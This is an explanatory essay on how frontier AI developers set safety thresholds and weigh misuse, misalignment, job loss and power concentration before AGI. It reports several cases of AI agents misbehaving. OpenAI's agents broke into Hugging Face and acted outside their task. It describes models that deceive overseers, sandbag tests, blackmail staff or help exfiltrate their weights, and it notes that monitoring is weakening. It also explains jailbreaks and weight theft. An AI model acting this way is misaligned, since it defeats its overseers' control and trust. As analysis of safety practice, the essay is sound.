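# How AI developers handle safety and societal concerns before AGI

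## What frontier developers are and how a concern becomes a decision

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) are the usual examples, and Microsoft, Meta and xAI (Grok) also train their own large models. The UK government, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a company can fall out of the group if its models stop improving. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants a firmer threshold. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* discusses his 2026 request for a standards body inside the US government that would govern any company whose models pass certain technical benchmarks.

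OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The definition is not settled. OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter, a statement of principles, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic tends to use the term "transformative AI". OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it expected AI to have a broad impact on society before AGI.

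Some concerns are about misuse, where someone might use a model to break into computers or make a weapon. Others are about misalignment, where a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and users did not intend. Even a model that does exactly what its users want could upset the labour market or shift power towards whoever owns it.

### Rules for systems that nobody has built

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which are rules for what safeguards a company must have when its models reach dangerous capabilities. A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as training a model to refuse, limiting who may use it, or protecting it from theft. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each contains capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at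 which the company must have stronger safeguards. Many of the thresholds describe abilities that no model had when the company set them.

This is an odd thing for a company to do, and the main reason for it is timing. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, uses the example of AI that helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon. When he wrote, researchers had no such systems to study, no incidents to learn from and no statistics. Solid answers might come only after clearly dangerous systems exist, and by then the danger may already be large. Some safeguards are also slow to build. To protect its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a capable thief, a company has to change its hardware, its networks and the way its staff work. If it waits for proof of danger, the dangerous capability can arrive before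 the safeguards are ready.

A developer cannot wait until release day to act. The UK government has pointed out that a model can do harm while it is still in development if it leaks, is stolen, or something goes wrong during internal deployment, which means use by the developer's own staff. In the same guidance, the government suggests buffer thresholds, where a company sets its trigger below the level that worries it so that the work starts early enough.

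The longer a safeguard takes to build, the further below the dangerous level a company must start work on it. Anthropic recalled in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) finding that the computation behind the largest models was growing tenfold a year. If that pace holds and, as a crude assumption, danger rises with computation, a company that needs a year to build a safeguard must start when its models use a tenth of the computation of the dangerous one. A company that needs six months must start at about a third. Timing is harder in practice because large models sometimes gain abilities suddenly, as Anthropic warned.

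Another argument for setting thresholds in advance is accountability. The UK government advised companies to define thresholds through specific observations, so that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. A company that has done this can act at once, and outsiders can hold it to what it wrote. Otherwise, it has to decide when it has already built an expensive model and rivals are close behind.

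The obvious objection to writing rules before the evidence is in is that they will often be wrong. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called the company's early nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT‑2 "a misplaced worry". He says the episode led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and using what goes wrong to improve safeguards. Early rules can also underestimate risks, and Anthropic conceded in 2023 that armchair planning might miss large problems altogether.

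Karnofsky accepts most of this. He compares the early frameworks to a rough first product that a software company releases to find its faults. Risk management as mature as nuclear power's could take decades to develop, and he thinks it unrealistic either to stop AI development or to leave it unrestricted until then. In his view, critics should ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it ever answers the questions it left open. That seems right as far as it goes, though being able to revise a framework easily also makes it easy for a company to loosen it.

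### The founding statements

The companies had been making promises of this sort for years before they had frameworks.

- **2014.** When Google bought DeepMind, the deal reportedly included an ethics board, which became public through a leak to the news site The Information, where Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported it. Three years later DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board or what it discussed, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*
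- **2018.** OpenAI published its Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered that April. OpenAI committed itself to the research needed to make AGI safe and, under certain conditions, to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first.
- **March 2023.** In "Core views on AI safety", Anthropic wrote that no one yet knew how to train very powerful systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. It announced a plan to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards.
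- **May 2023.** Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.
- **May 2024.** At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, Meta and xAI among them, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", in the words of the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

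Over those ten years the promises became much easier to check. Nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether its board had done anything. By contrast, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the Seoul signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Meta's signature suggests that a company can accept thresholds without its leaders signing the extinction warning.

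But the Seoul promises are voluntary, and each company judges for itself whether its risks stay below its thresholds. It is also allowed to withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

### From worry to decision

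Turning a concern into a decision about a model involves several distinct jobs, often done by different people in the company. The order below is simplified. The example is the fear that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and most of the details come from OpenAI.

1. The company *states* the concern. Altman wrote in 2026 that extremely capable models might make it easier to create a new pathogen, and that no laboratory could secure a good future alone.
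2. It *selects* which concerns get a formal threshold, a choice for which OpenAI has published criteria. Biological threats were in OpenAI's first framework, of 2023, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, and they remain in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document that also covers cyber offence and loss of control.
3. Staff *research* how the harm would come about. For a pathogen, they ask which stages of the work a model could help with, for what kind of person, and how much. Google DeepMind (2025) uses this sort of threat modelling to find the capability level at which a model needs heavier security.
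4. They *test* the model. A test of what a model can do or tends to do is an evaluation, and here it should measure uplift: how much the model improves a person's chance of completing the harmful task, compared with other tools. Testers might set beginners who have the model against beginners who have only textbooks and a search engine.
5. Senior people *review* the results. At OpenAI this falls to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which assesses risk levels and safeguards and makes recommendations to management. It has to judge the residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, so for the pathogen it asks whether a determined beginner could still get round the refusals and the monitoring.
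6. Management *decides*. Under the rules that OpenAI described in early 2025, it could go on developing a model that still scored "high" on biological risk after safeguards, but it could not release it. A committee of OpenAI's board can also delay a major release.
7. After release the company *responds* to what happens. If a user gets real help towards a pathogen, staff close the account and tell the safety teams how the user managed it.
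8. It *revises* its tests, its safeguards or the framework itself. Had beginners got further than the evaluations predicted, the company would need a better evaluation, or a lower threshold.

Uplift can be measured as a ratio or as a difference, and the two can give different impressions. If 1 beginner in 100 succeeds with textbooks and 3 in 100 succeed with the model, the model has tripled the chance of success but added only two percentage points. Which figure should worry a reviewer depends on how many people will try and how bad one success would be, and tests of the model can't measure either.

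Two kinds of document carry the evidence between these jobs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI treats a rigorous safety case as a goal, because the standards of aviation and nuclear power are hard to match. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. Companies also bring in outside assessors, which are independent organisations that test the models or examine the safety practices. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says one purpose is to protect against its own blind spots.

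Safety decisions can come well before release, although the list makes release look like the one big decision, and for a while it more or less was. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards that begin during research, when staff contain models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and continue through internal deployment to public release. That September, OpenAI had argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Reviewers may therefore assess the same model several times. This makes sense for the pathogen worry, because a thief who took the weights halfway through training could remove the model's refusals before the public had ever used it.

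Companies publish their statements, frameworks and system cards, but keep most of their research and nearly all of their review private. Outsiders can still do a crude check by taking a concern the company has stated, looking for its threshold in the framework, and then looking for the matching test in the system card. A missing threshold or test does not prove neglect, since a company may handle a concern without a threshold, but it gives outsiders something specific to ask about.

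### How much time is left before AGI

By late 2026, AI agents, models that take actions on a computer in pursuit of a goal, work for hours without a person stepping in and do part of the developers' own research. This has already strained the procedure. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that the company had trained for long tasks and given to a limited number of its staff. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole run of actions, and then restored limited access. In August, after its agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

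People disagree about how close current AI is to AGI. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story reposted by Head Topics, reports that some researchers worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more powerful AI on its own, and that a recent account of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development has increased that worry. Hassabis has said that humanity stands in the "foothills of the singularity". But he also told Kantrowitz that getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet" in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, an interview online by March 2026.

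These two remarks are compatible, and they show where much of the disagreement lies. A system might do most tasks well when someone sets them, yet be unable to learn a job over months as a new employee does. Whether that counts as AGI depends on the definition, but the timing problem arises under any definition. If AI speeds up AI research, less time will pass between the first sign of a dangerous ability and the ability itself, while a safeguard that takes a year will still take a year unless AI speeds that up too. According to a November summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI holds that its ability to understand, align and secure its models must always stay a step ahead of what they can do.

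For the period after AGI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a set level. The levels would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next stretch of text. If laboratories could agree on the measurement, such thresholds would remove the need to settle when AGI has arrived. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

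## Stating the concerns

Developers state their concerns in essays, policy papers and frameworks, often using different names for the same concern. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sorts the ways AI could do harm into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It groups them by who intends the harm, if anyone does, because that largely determines which safeguards could help. Cyberattacks therefore don't have their own group, since a hacker might order an attack or a model might launch one that nobody asked for, and a company needs different defences against each.

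Shah and colleagues considered only severe harm, meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity. They had in mind AI that matches or exceeds the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they left new risks from superintelligence for later. They also warned that the groups overlap and don't cover everything, which matters for several of the societal concerns.

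### Misuse

Misuse starts with someone who already wants to do damage but lacks the skill, staff or time. They get access to a capable model, either by tricking a public product into answering requests it would normally refuse (a jailbreak) or by stealing the model's weights and training it to stop refusing. The model then does what the person could not. For example, it could find a flaw in a water company's control system and write the code to exploit it.

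OpenAI treats the cyber risk from AI as a present danger. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and that there is little time to use the best models to secure critical systems first. So much of the world runs on computers that an AI agent could do a lot of damage without a body. He also briefly mentions engineered pathogens.

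Google DeepMind's definition of misuse counts only harm that goes against the developer's wishes. If a developer's own executives used their model to seize power, or sold it to a government for mass surveillance, the harm would be deliberate but would fall outside the definition. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) comes closer to covering such cases, since it discusses misuse for seizing power separately from misuse for destruction.

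### Misalignment

Google DeepMind counts harm as misalignment only if the system causes it knowingly, but it uses "knowingly" very broadly. The term covers cases where the model acts, as if by instinct, on a bias it learned in training, and even cases where training has convinced the model that a harmful action is good. One example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that pass its human overseers' checks, even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong.

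Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers write down principles, usually have another AI score the model's actions against them, and reward the model accordingly. This works well on average, but it only shapes behaviour in the situations that come up in training. More capable models are used in situations further from those, and nobody can be sure that the principles will carry over. Pachocki gives the example of the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings.

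Developers can also try to build on the better-behaved parts of a model's initial training text. According to Pachocki, this approach tends to fail if a company then trains the model hard on very difficult goals, because the model can learn to twist good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

The remaining steps depend on people missing the problem. The model passes its tests because they are too similar to its training, and the company gives it access to real systems. At that stage, OpenAI mainly hopes to catch the fault by monitoring the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes out before it acts. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's evaluations show this monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

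In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want something terrible. They think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. Much depends on whom the model is aligned with. A model that follows its developer can refuse a malicious customer, but then the developer has to be trustworthy, which is the same gap found in the definition of misuse.

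The two dangers may also combine. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company. Pachocki expects an agent trained to do harm to go beyond what its trainer intended. A developer that plans for only one danger could be unprepared for either scenario.

### Mistakes and structural risks

A mistake is harm an AI system causes without knowing that it will. Suppose an agent runs a power grid and has no record that one transmission line needs maintenance. It overloads the line, which burns out and leaves a city without power. Because nobody intended the harm, its developer can rely on ordinary safety engineering, such as testing the agent more, releasing it in stages, checking its actions before they take effect, and keeping it out of the highest-stakes situations.

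Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because practices like these have already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, though they admit this is partly because severe harm is such a high bar. The comparison with people may not hold, because human operators tend to make different mistakes at different times, while copies of one model share their blind spots and could all overload their lines at once. Even after a single blackout, investigators would need to find out what the agent had registered about the line before they could tell whether the cause was a mistake or misalignment.

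Structural risks come from many people, organisations or AI systems acting on one another. Changing one person's behaviour, or fixing one system, would not have prevented the harm. For example, an employer replaces a few junior analysts with an AI agent, saves money and breaks no rule. Thousands of other employers do the same within a few years. The jobs in which young people would have learned the profession then disappear, though no single employer made that decision.

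An AI developer might prefer to spend longer on testing, but it fears that its competitors won't, so it tests for less time and gives them the same reason to hurry. Google DeepMind's researchers mention the danger of this race to the bottom, but they put structural risks outside the scope of their technical plan because these risks often call for new norms or institutions that one company cannot create.

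### The societal concerns

Job loss is probably the societal concern that developers state most plainly. In his essay, Amodei predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) lists massive job loss first among his warnings. OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposes a public wealth fund and trials of a four-day week, among other measures, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*.

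One concern is that AI could concentrate power by removing a check that people hardly notice. Anyone who wants to dominate a country or a market today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials or engineers, who can refuse. Pachocki fears that a few people with a large computer could do what once took thousands of experts, so refusals would matter much less. AI could also help a government watch and influence its population. Amodei writes that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies him, according to You On AI Field Guide's *The Adolescence of Technology*.

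Manipulation can belong to almost any of the four groups. Someone who orders a million tailored pieces of propaganda is misusing a model. An agent that blackmails an employee to finish its task, as Pachocki expects some future agents to do, is misaligned. If companies compete for users' attention, their products could become manipulative without anyone planning it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

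Emotional reliance builds up more slowly. A lonely person starts talking to a chatbot that is always available and rarely disagrees. Conversations with other people start to feel like hard work, so the person has fewer of them and depends on the chatbot more. OpenAI raised this possibility in its 2024 system card for GPT‑4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. Amodei's essay mentions addiction to AI in a short chapter on indirect effects.

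Military use is hard to classify because a government may use a model for war with the developer's full agreement. The harm is then neither misuse nor misalignment as Google DeepMind defines them. Amodei treats military advantage as one way a state could seize power.

Concern about the welfare of AI systems fits none of the four groups, which all cover harm that AI does to people. Nobody knows whether a model can have experiences that matter morally. If one can, the harm to AI systems could be enormous, because a company can run millions of copies and would have little idea that anything was wrong. Anthropic began a research programme on the question in 2025.

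| Concern | What the developer fears | Who states it, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user turns a model on infrastructure or helps make a pathogen | OpenAI: Pachocki's essay. Anthropic: Amodei's essay. Google DeepMind: Shah and colleagues |
| Misalignment | A model acts against its developer's intent and people lose control | OpenAI: Pachocki's essay. Anthropic: Amodei's essay. Google DeepMind: Shah and colleagues |
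| Mistakes | An agent does damage that it had no way to foresee | Google DeepMind: Shah and colleagues |
| Job loss | Employers replace workers faster than the workers can adapt | OpenAI: *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Anthropic: Amodei's essay |
| Concentrated power | A few people no longer need anyone else's cooperation | OpenAI: Pachocki's essay. Anthropic: Amodei's essay |
| Manipulation | People or agents use AI to deceive and pressure others | OpenAI: Pachocki's essay. Anthropic: Amodei's essay. Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework |
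| Emotional reliance | Users withdraw from other people | OpenAI: GPT‑4o system card. Anthropic: Amodei's essay |
| Military use | A state gains overwhelming force | Anthropic: Amodei's essay |
| AI welfare | Developers harm systems that can suffer | Anthropic: its model welfare programme |

Much of the table is based on essays by chief executives or chief scientists, which do not bind their companies the way a framework is supposed to.

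### How the warnings changed

In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, called this one of the company's starkest warnings yet. OpenAI nevertheless expected daily life to "feel surprisingly constant" and wanted minimal extra regulation for AI about as capable as the systems of the time. It said safety research could help to answer whether the whole field should slow down as self-improving systems came closer. The post's firmest rule was that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them.

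Amodei published his essay two months later. He described a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could be as little as one to two years away, and that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He also wrote that he was not claiming that any of the risks were certain or even likely, and he asked for limited rules until there was evidence for stronger ones.

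Some readers found this too mild. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi objected to Amodei's use of "quasi-religious" for people who worry more than he does, and complained that Amodei's essay never engages with their arguments. He also thought the essay short-sighted, because it considers AI at the level of "geniuses in a datacenter" and then assumes, in effect, that progress mostly stops there. That seems a fair criticism of an essay about risk, because a pause at exactly that point would be surprising if AI can do AI research at that level.

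Self-improvement was the main subject by September 2026. On September 6, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's internal results led him to strongly expect that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, described how the harm might happen. AI could take over more of the research, and people could stop understanding the work they are supposed to oversee and lose practical control of AI development. "From here, AI could become more dangerous, less aligned," OpenAI wrote, as quoted in Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’*. The company called the Hugging Face incident a preview of such risks, though not a direct result of self-improvement.

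Unlike in November, OpenAI could now cite an incident of its own. Its warning also applied to the period before deployment, which its firmest rule in November did not cover.

OpenAI also wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. The word "fully" matters because, according to an Associated Press report cited by Mint, some companies count any feedback from AI into model development as self-improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process. The weaker form of the process that worries OpenAI is already well under way. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents, and researchers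 at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, writes that one might expect the laboratories to increase human oversight after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, yet they intend to automate AI development, which necessarily reduces it. Pachocki more or less concedes this tension and describes a structural risk in which he is a participant. He says that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but that he does not think greatly accelerating the research is the right choice for the field as a whole. OpenAI also believes that automated research could make advanced intelligence cheaper for people worldwide, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards*.

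### The dispute over motives

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when their warnings grew louder, and Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) discusses what they had to gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said calls for caution make the big laboratories look like the safest bet for investors and suppliers, which helps keep smaller competitors out. Quartz had already noted that Amodei was helping to lead the gold rush he described, and called his essay a "positioning statement".

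Others suspect that the companies want to write their own rules. Conrad Stosz used to lead the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests some of their models. He noted that the companies were proposing to set their own auditing terms and choose who would grade them, rather than asking for more oversight from that agency. He now works for a company that does such evaluations, so he has a stake in the rules, but his observation is easy to check. OpenAI's September proposal fits it reasonably well. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the company said its standards would not automatically lead to licences, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements. This counts against the cruder suspicion that OpenAI wants a licence that small rivals can't afford.

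Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes a different complaint. She told the Associated Press that talk of extinction pushes aside existing dangers, and that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. Her complaint fits Pachocki's essay, which gives concentrated power and human agency one paragraph near the end, and to some degree the Google DeepMind paper, which leaves out structural risks. It fits Amodei's essay less well. In the audio version from LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), which lasts just under two hours, jobs and economic power take up about 23 minutes and AI acting on its own about 26. But the indirect effects, which include emotional reliance, get only four minutes, and most of the essay concerns AI that does not exist yet. Shoker is right about the emphasis, though that doesn't make the future dangers any less real.

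Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Donald Trump that there had been too much alarm about AI. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" and said that if experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". He also pointed to the civil and criminal liability that organisations may face for rogue agents. Liability could well work for a hacked website, where a victim can sue and a company can pay, but it is a poor answer to irreversible harm. Huang has a commercial interest too, since Nvidia supplies most of the chips and a slowdown could reduce its sales.

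The companies reply that they have acted on their concerns. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned its recent pause in training. OpenAI described pausing as a competitive disadvantage in its November 2026 post proposing limits on superintelligence, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A pause is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because it requires a company to give something up. But outsiders cannot see how much OpenAI gave up, and it paused after embarrassing incidents, when it also had legal and commercial reasons to be careful.

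Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If they keep the pledge, they would gain less personally from frightening people, although the company would still gain influence.

Admissions that make a product look worse are harder to explain as marketing. In an essay, Pachocki told customers and investors that OpenAI is losing some of its ability to monitor its own models. But he also praised GPT‑6 Astra as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, which could help sales.

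Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, and Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, calling for a pause. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left and wrote that the company fixes problems only after they emerge. It is hard to argue that they were trying to raise money for their former employers. However, Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that the companies' talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to do something about the danger. The departures therefore make the warnings more credible but weaken the companies' claim to be the careful developers.

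A company's warning can be true even if the company profits from it. The company's motives probably affect which dangers it emphasises and which remedies it prefers, so its list of concerns is likely to be incomplete. But those motives are little help in judging whether a particular concern is sound, which requires reading what the company has written.

### Four questions for a stated concern

Four questions help separate a concern that can guide a company's work from one that only expresses unease: does it describe how harm could occur, does it name an observable sign, is someone responsible for it, and would the company do anything if the sign appeared?

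In November 2025, OpenAI raised the possibility that "the fundamental socioeconomic contract will have to change", but it stated this concern poorly. It did not explain who would lose what, or how. It also did not say what would show that the contract was failing, though elsewhere in the post it recommends that laboratories and governments measure AI's effects and admits that the effect on jobs has been hard to predict. The statement makes nobody responsible for the problem and does not commit OpenAI to doing anything differently if the contract began to fail. OpenAI's later policy paper is better because it proposes concrete measures, but governments would have to carry out most of them.

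The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy raises the concern that a person with a basic scientific or technical education could use a model to make and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic tests whether a model can significantly help such a person, using versions of the model without the usual refusals. If the company cannot show that a model falls well short of this threshold, it treats the model as having reached it, as it did with Claude Opus 4. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then have to approve the release, and they must delay it if stronger safeguards are not in place. The weak point of the threshold is the word "significantly", which two careful testers could interpret differently.

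## Choosing which concerns get formal thresholds

Most concerns that developers state never get a threshold, but one that does can interfere with the company's plans. OpenAI has two threshold levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High in some area, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too, even if it never means to release the model. It has promised to then halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough.

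In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The finding was preliminary, but OpenAI still paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model that threatened millions of jobs could not trigger the same process, because OpenAI has no threshold for unemployment.

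### Five criteria

OpenAI published its rules for choosing in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
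3. *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure people in the thousands, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. *Net new*: without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for example) would not allow the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of attacker.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or it is bound to follow because nobody has a feasible remedy.

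OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing the list. The 2021 baseline matters because if OpenAI compared each model with whatever was on the market a month earlier, every model might add only a little and none would look new.

In 2025, biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met OpenAI's criteria for formal thresholds. OpenAI measures these capabilities before each major release. Its Safety Advisory Group approves a threat model for each area, which describes how the harm would come about.

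A concern can go without a formal threshold for reasons unrelated to its severity. A nuclear weapon could kill thousands of people at once, yet OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked list in 2025. The main reason seems to be that the risk is hard to measure. OpenAI explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and that a bomb-maker would also need fissile material and special equipment.

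Nuclear and radiological capabilities became a Research Category, OpenAI's label for areas that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria yet. Some other Research Categories do no direct damage but could undermine safeguards against other harms. For example, sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability on a test, could make a cyber evaluation worthless. The remaining Research Categories are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards.

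For a Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. It sets no High or Critical level for these categories, so a worrying result does not automatically stop a release. A Research Category can still add requirements for models that are High in a tracked area. For long-range autonomy, for example, OpenAI plans to require a report on those models' safeguards against misalignment.

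### Cyberattack, persuasion and unemployment

OpenAI has not published an assessment of each concern against each criterion, so the table below is a reconstruction. The unemployment column applies the criteria to a concern they were probably never meant to cover.

| Criterion | Cyberattack | Persuasion | Mass unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes: an agent breaks into a power company | Yes: tailored propaganda stirs up violence or swings an election | Yes: employers replace workers faster than new jobs appear |
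| Measurable | Yes: testers can give the model practice systems to attack | Partly: experiments can detect changed opinions, but not what a country will do | Partly: tests show which tasks a model can do, but not whom employers will dismiss |
| Severe | Yes | Uncertain: it depends on what the persuaded people do | Probably, if lost wages count as economic damage |
| Net new | Yes, at a large enough scale | Arguable: propaganda is old, but a million personal versions of it are not | Arguable: automation is old, but not across most office work at once |
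| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes: the lights go out at once | Mostly no, though nobody can easily rerun an election | Mostly no: it takes years, and governments can respond |

Cyberattacks easily meet the criteria. Unemployment might meet the severity criterion, since four million people who each lose a $50,000 salary for a year would lose $200 billion in total. But their employers would keep much of that money, and OpenAI does not explain whether such a transfer counts as damage. Unemployment most clearly fails the last criterion.

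The five criteria also don't mention that a threshold is only useful if the developer has a safeguard to apply when a model crosses it. OpenAI can train a model to refuse to help make a virus, but training it to refuse office work would ruin the product.

Persuasion is the disputed case. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not name the criterion they fail. It also argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, but so do pandemics, and OpenAI lists work on pandemic preparedness among its responses to a Critical biological model. OpenAI had been measuring persuasion until then, so difficulty of measurement can't fully explain the exclusion. The most likely reasons are that persuasion would lead to thousands of deaths only through a long chain of events, and that the harm builds up slowly.

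However, AI self-improvement also causes harm indirectly. OpenAI justified tracking it as a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk, which it described as a "hard-to-track" acceleration with consequences that are hard to predict. Tracking it seems right, given how much else could go wrong if people lost control of AI research. But if self-improvement meets these criteria, OpenAI could probably have argued that persuasion does too. Applying the criteria still requires judgement, though they make OpenAI's judgement easier to challenge.

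### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already risen to "medium" on persuasion, and Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above "medium". One more step up could therefore have blocked a release, which made the timing of the change look suspicious. However, OpenAI scrapped the low and medium levels for every category at the same time, and no public evidence shows that it made the change to avoid a blocked release.

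According to Fortune, several safety experts praised the new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for its clearer categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) left persuasion to OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. None of these sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold a model back.

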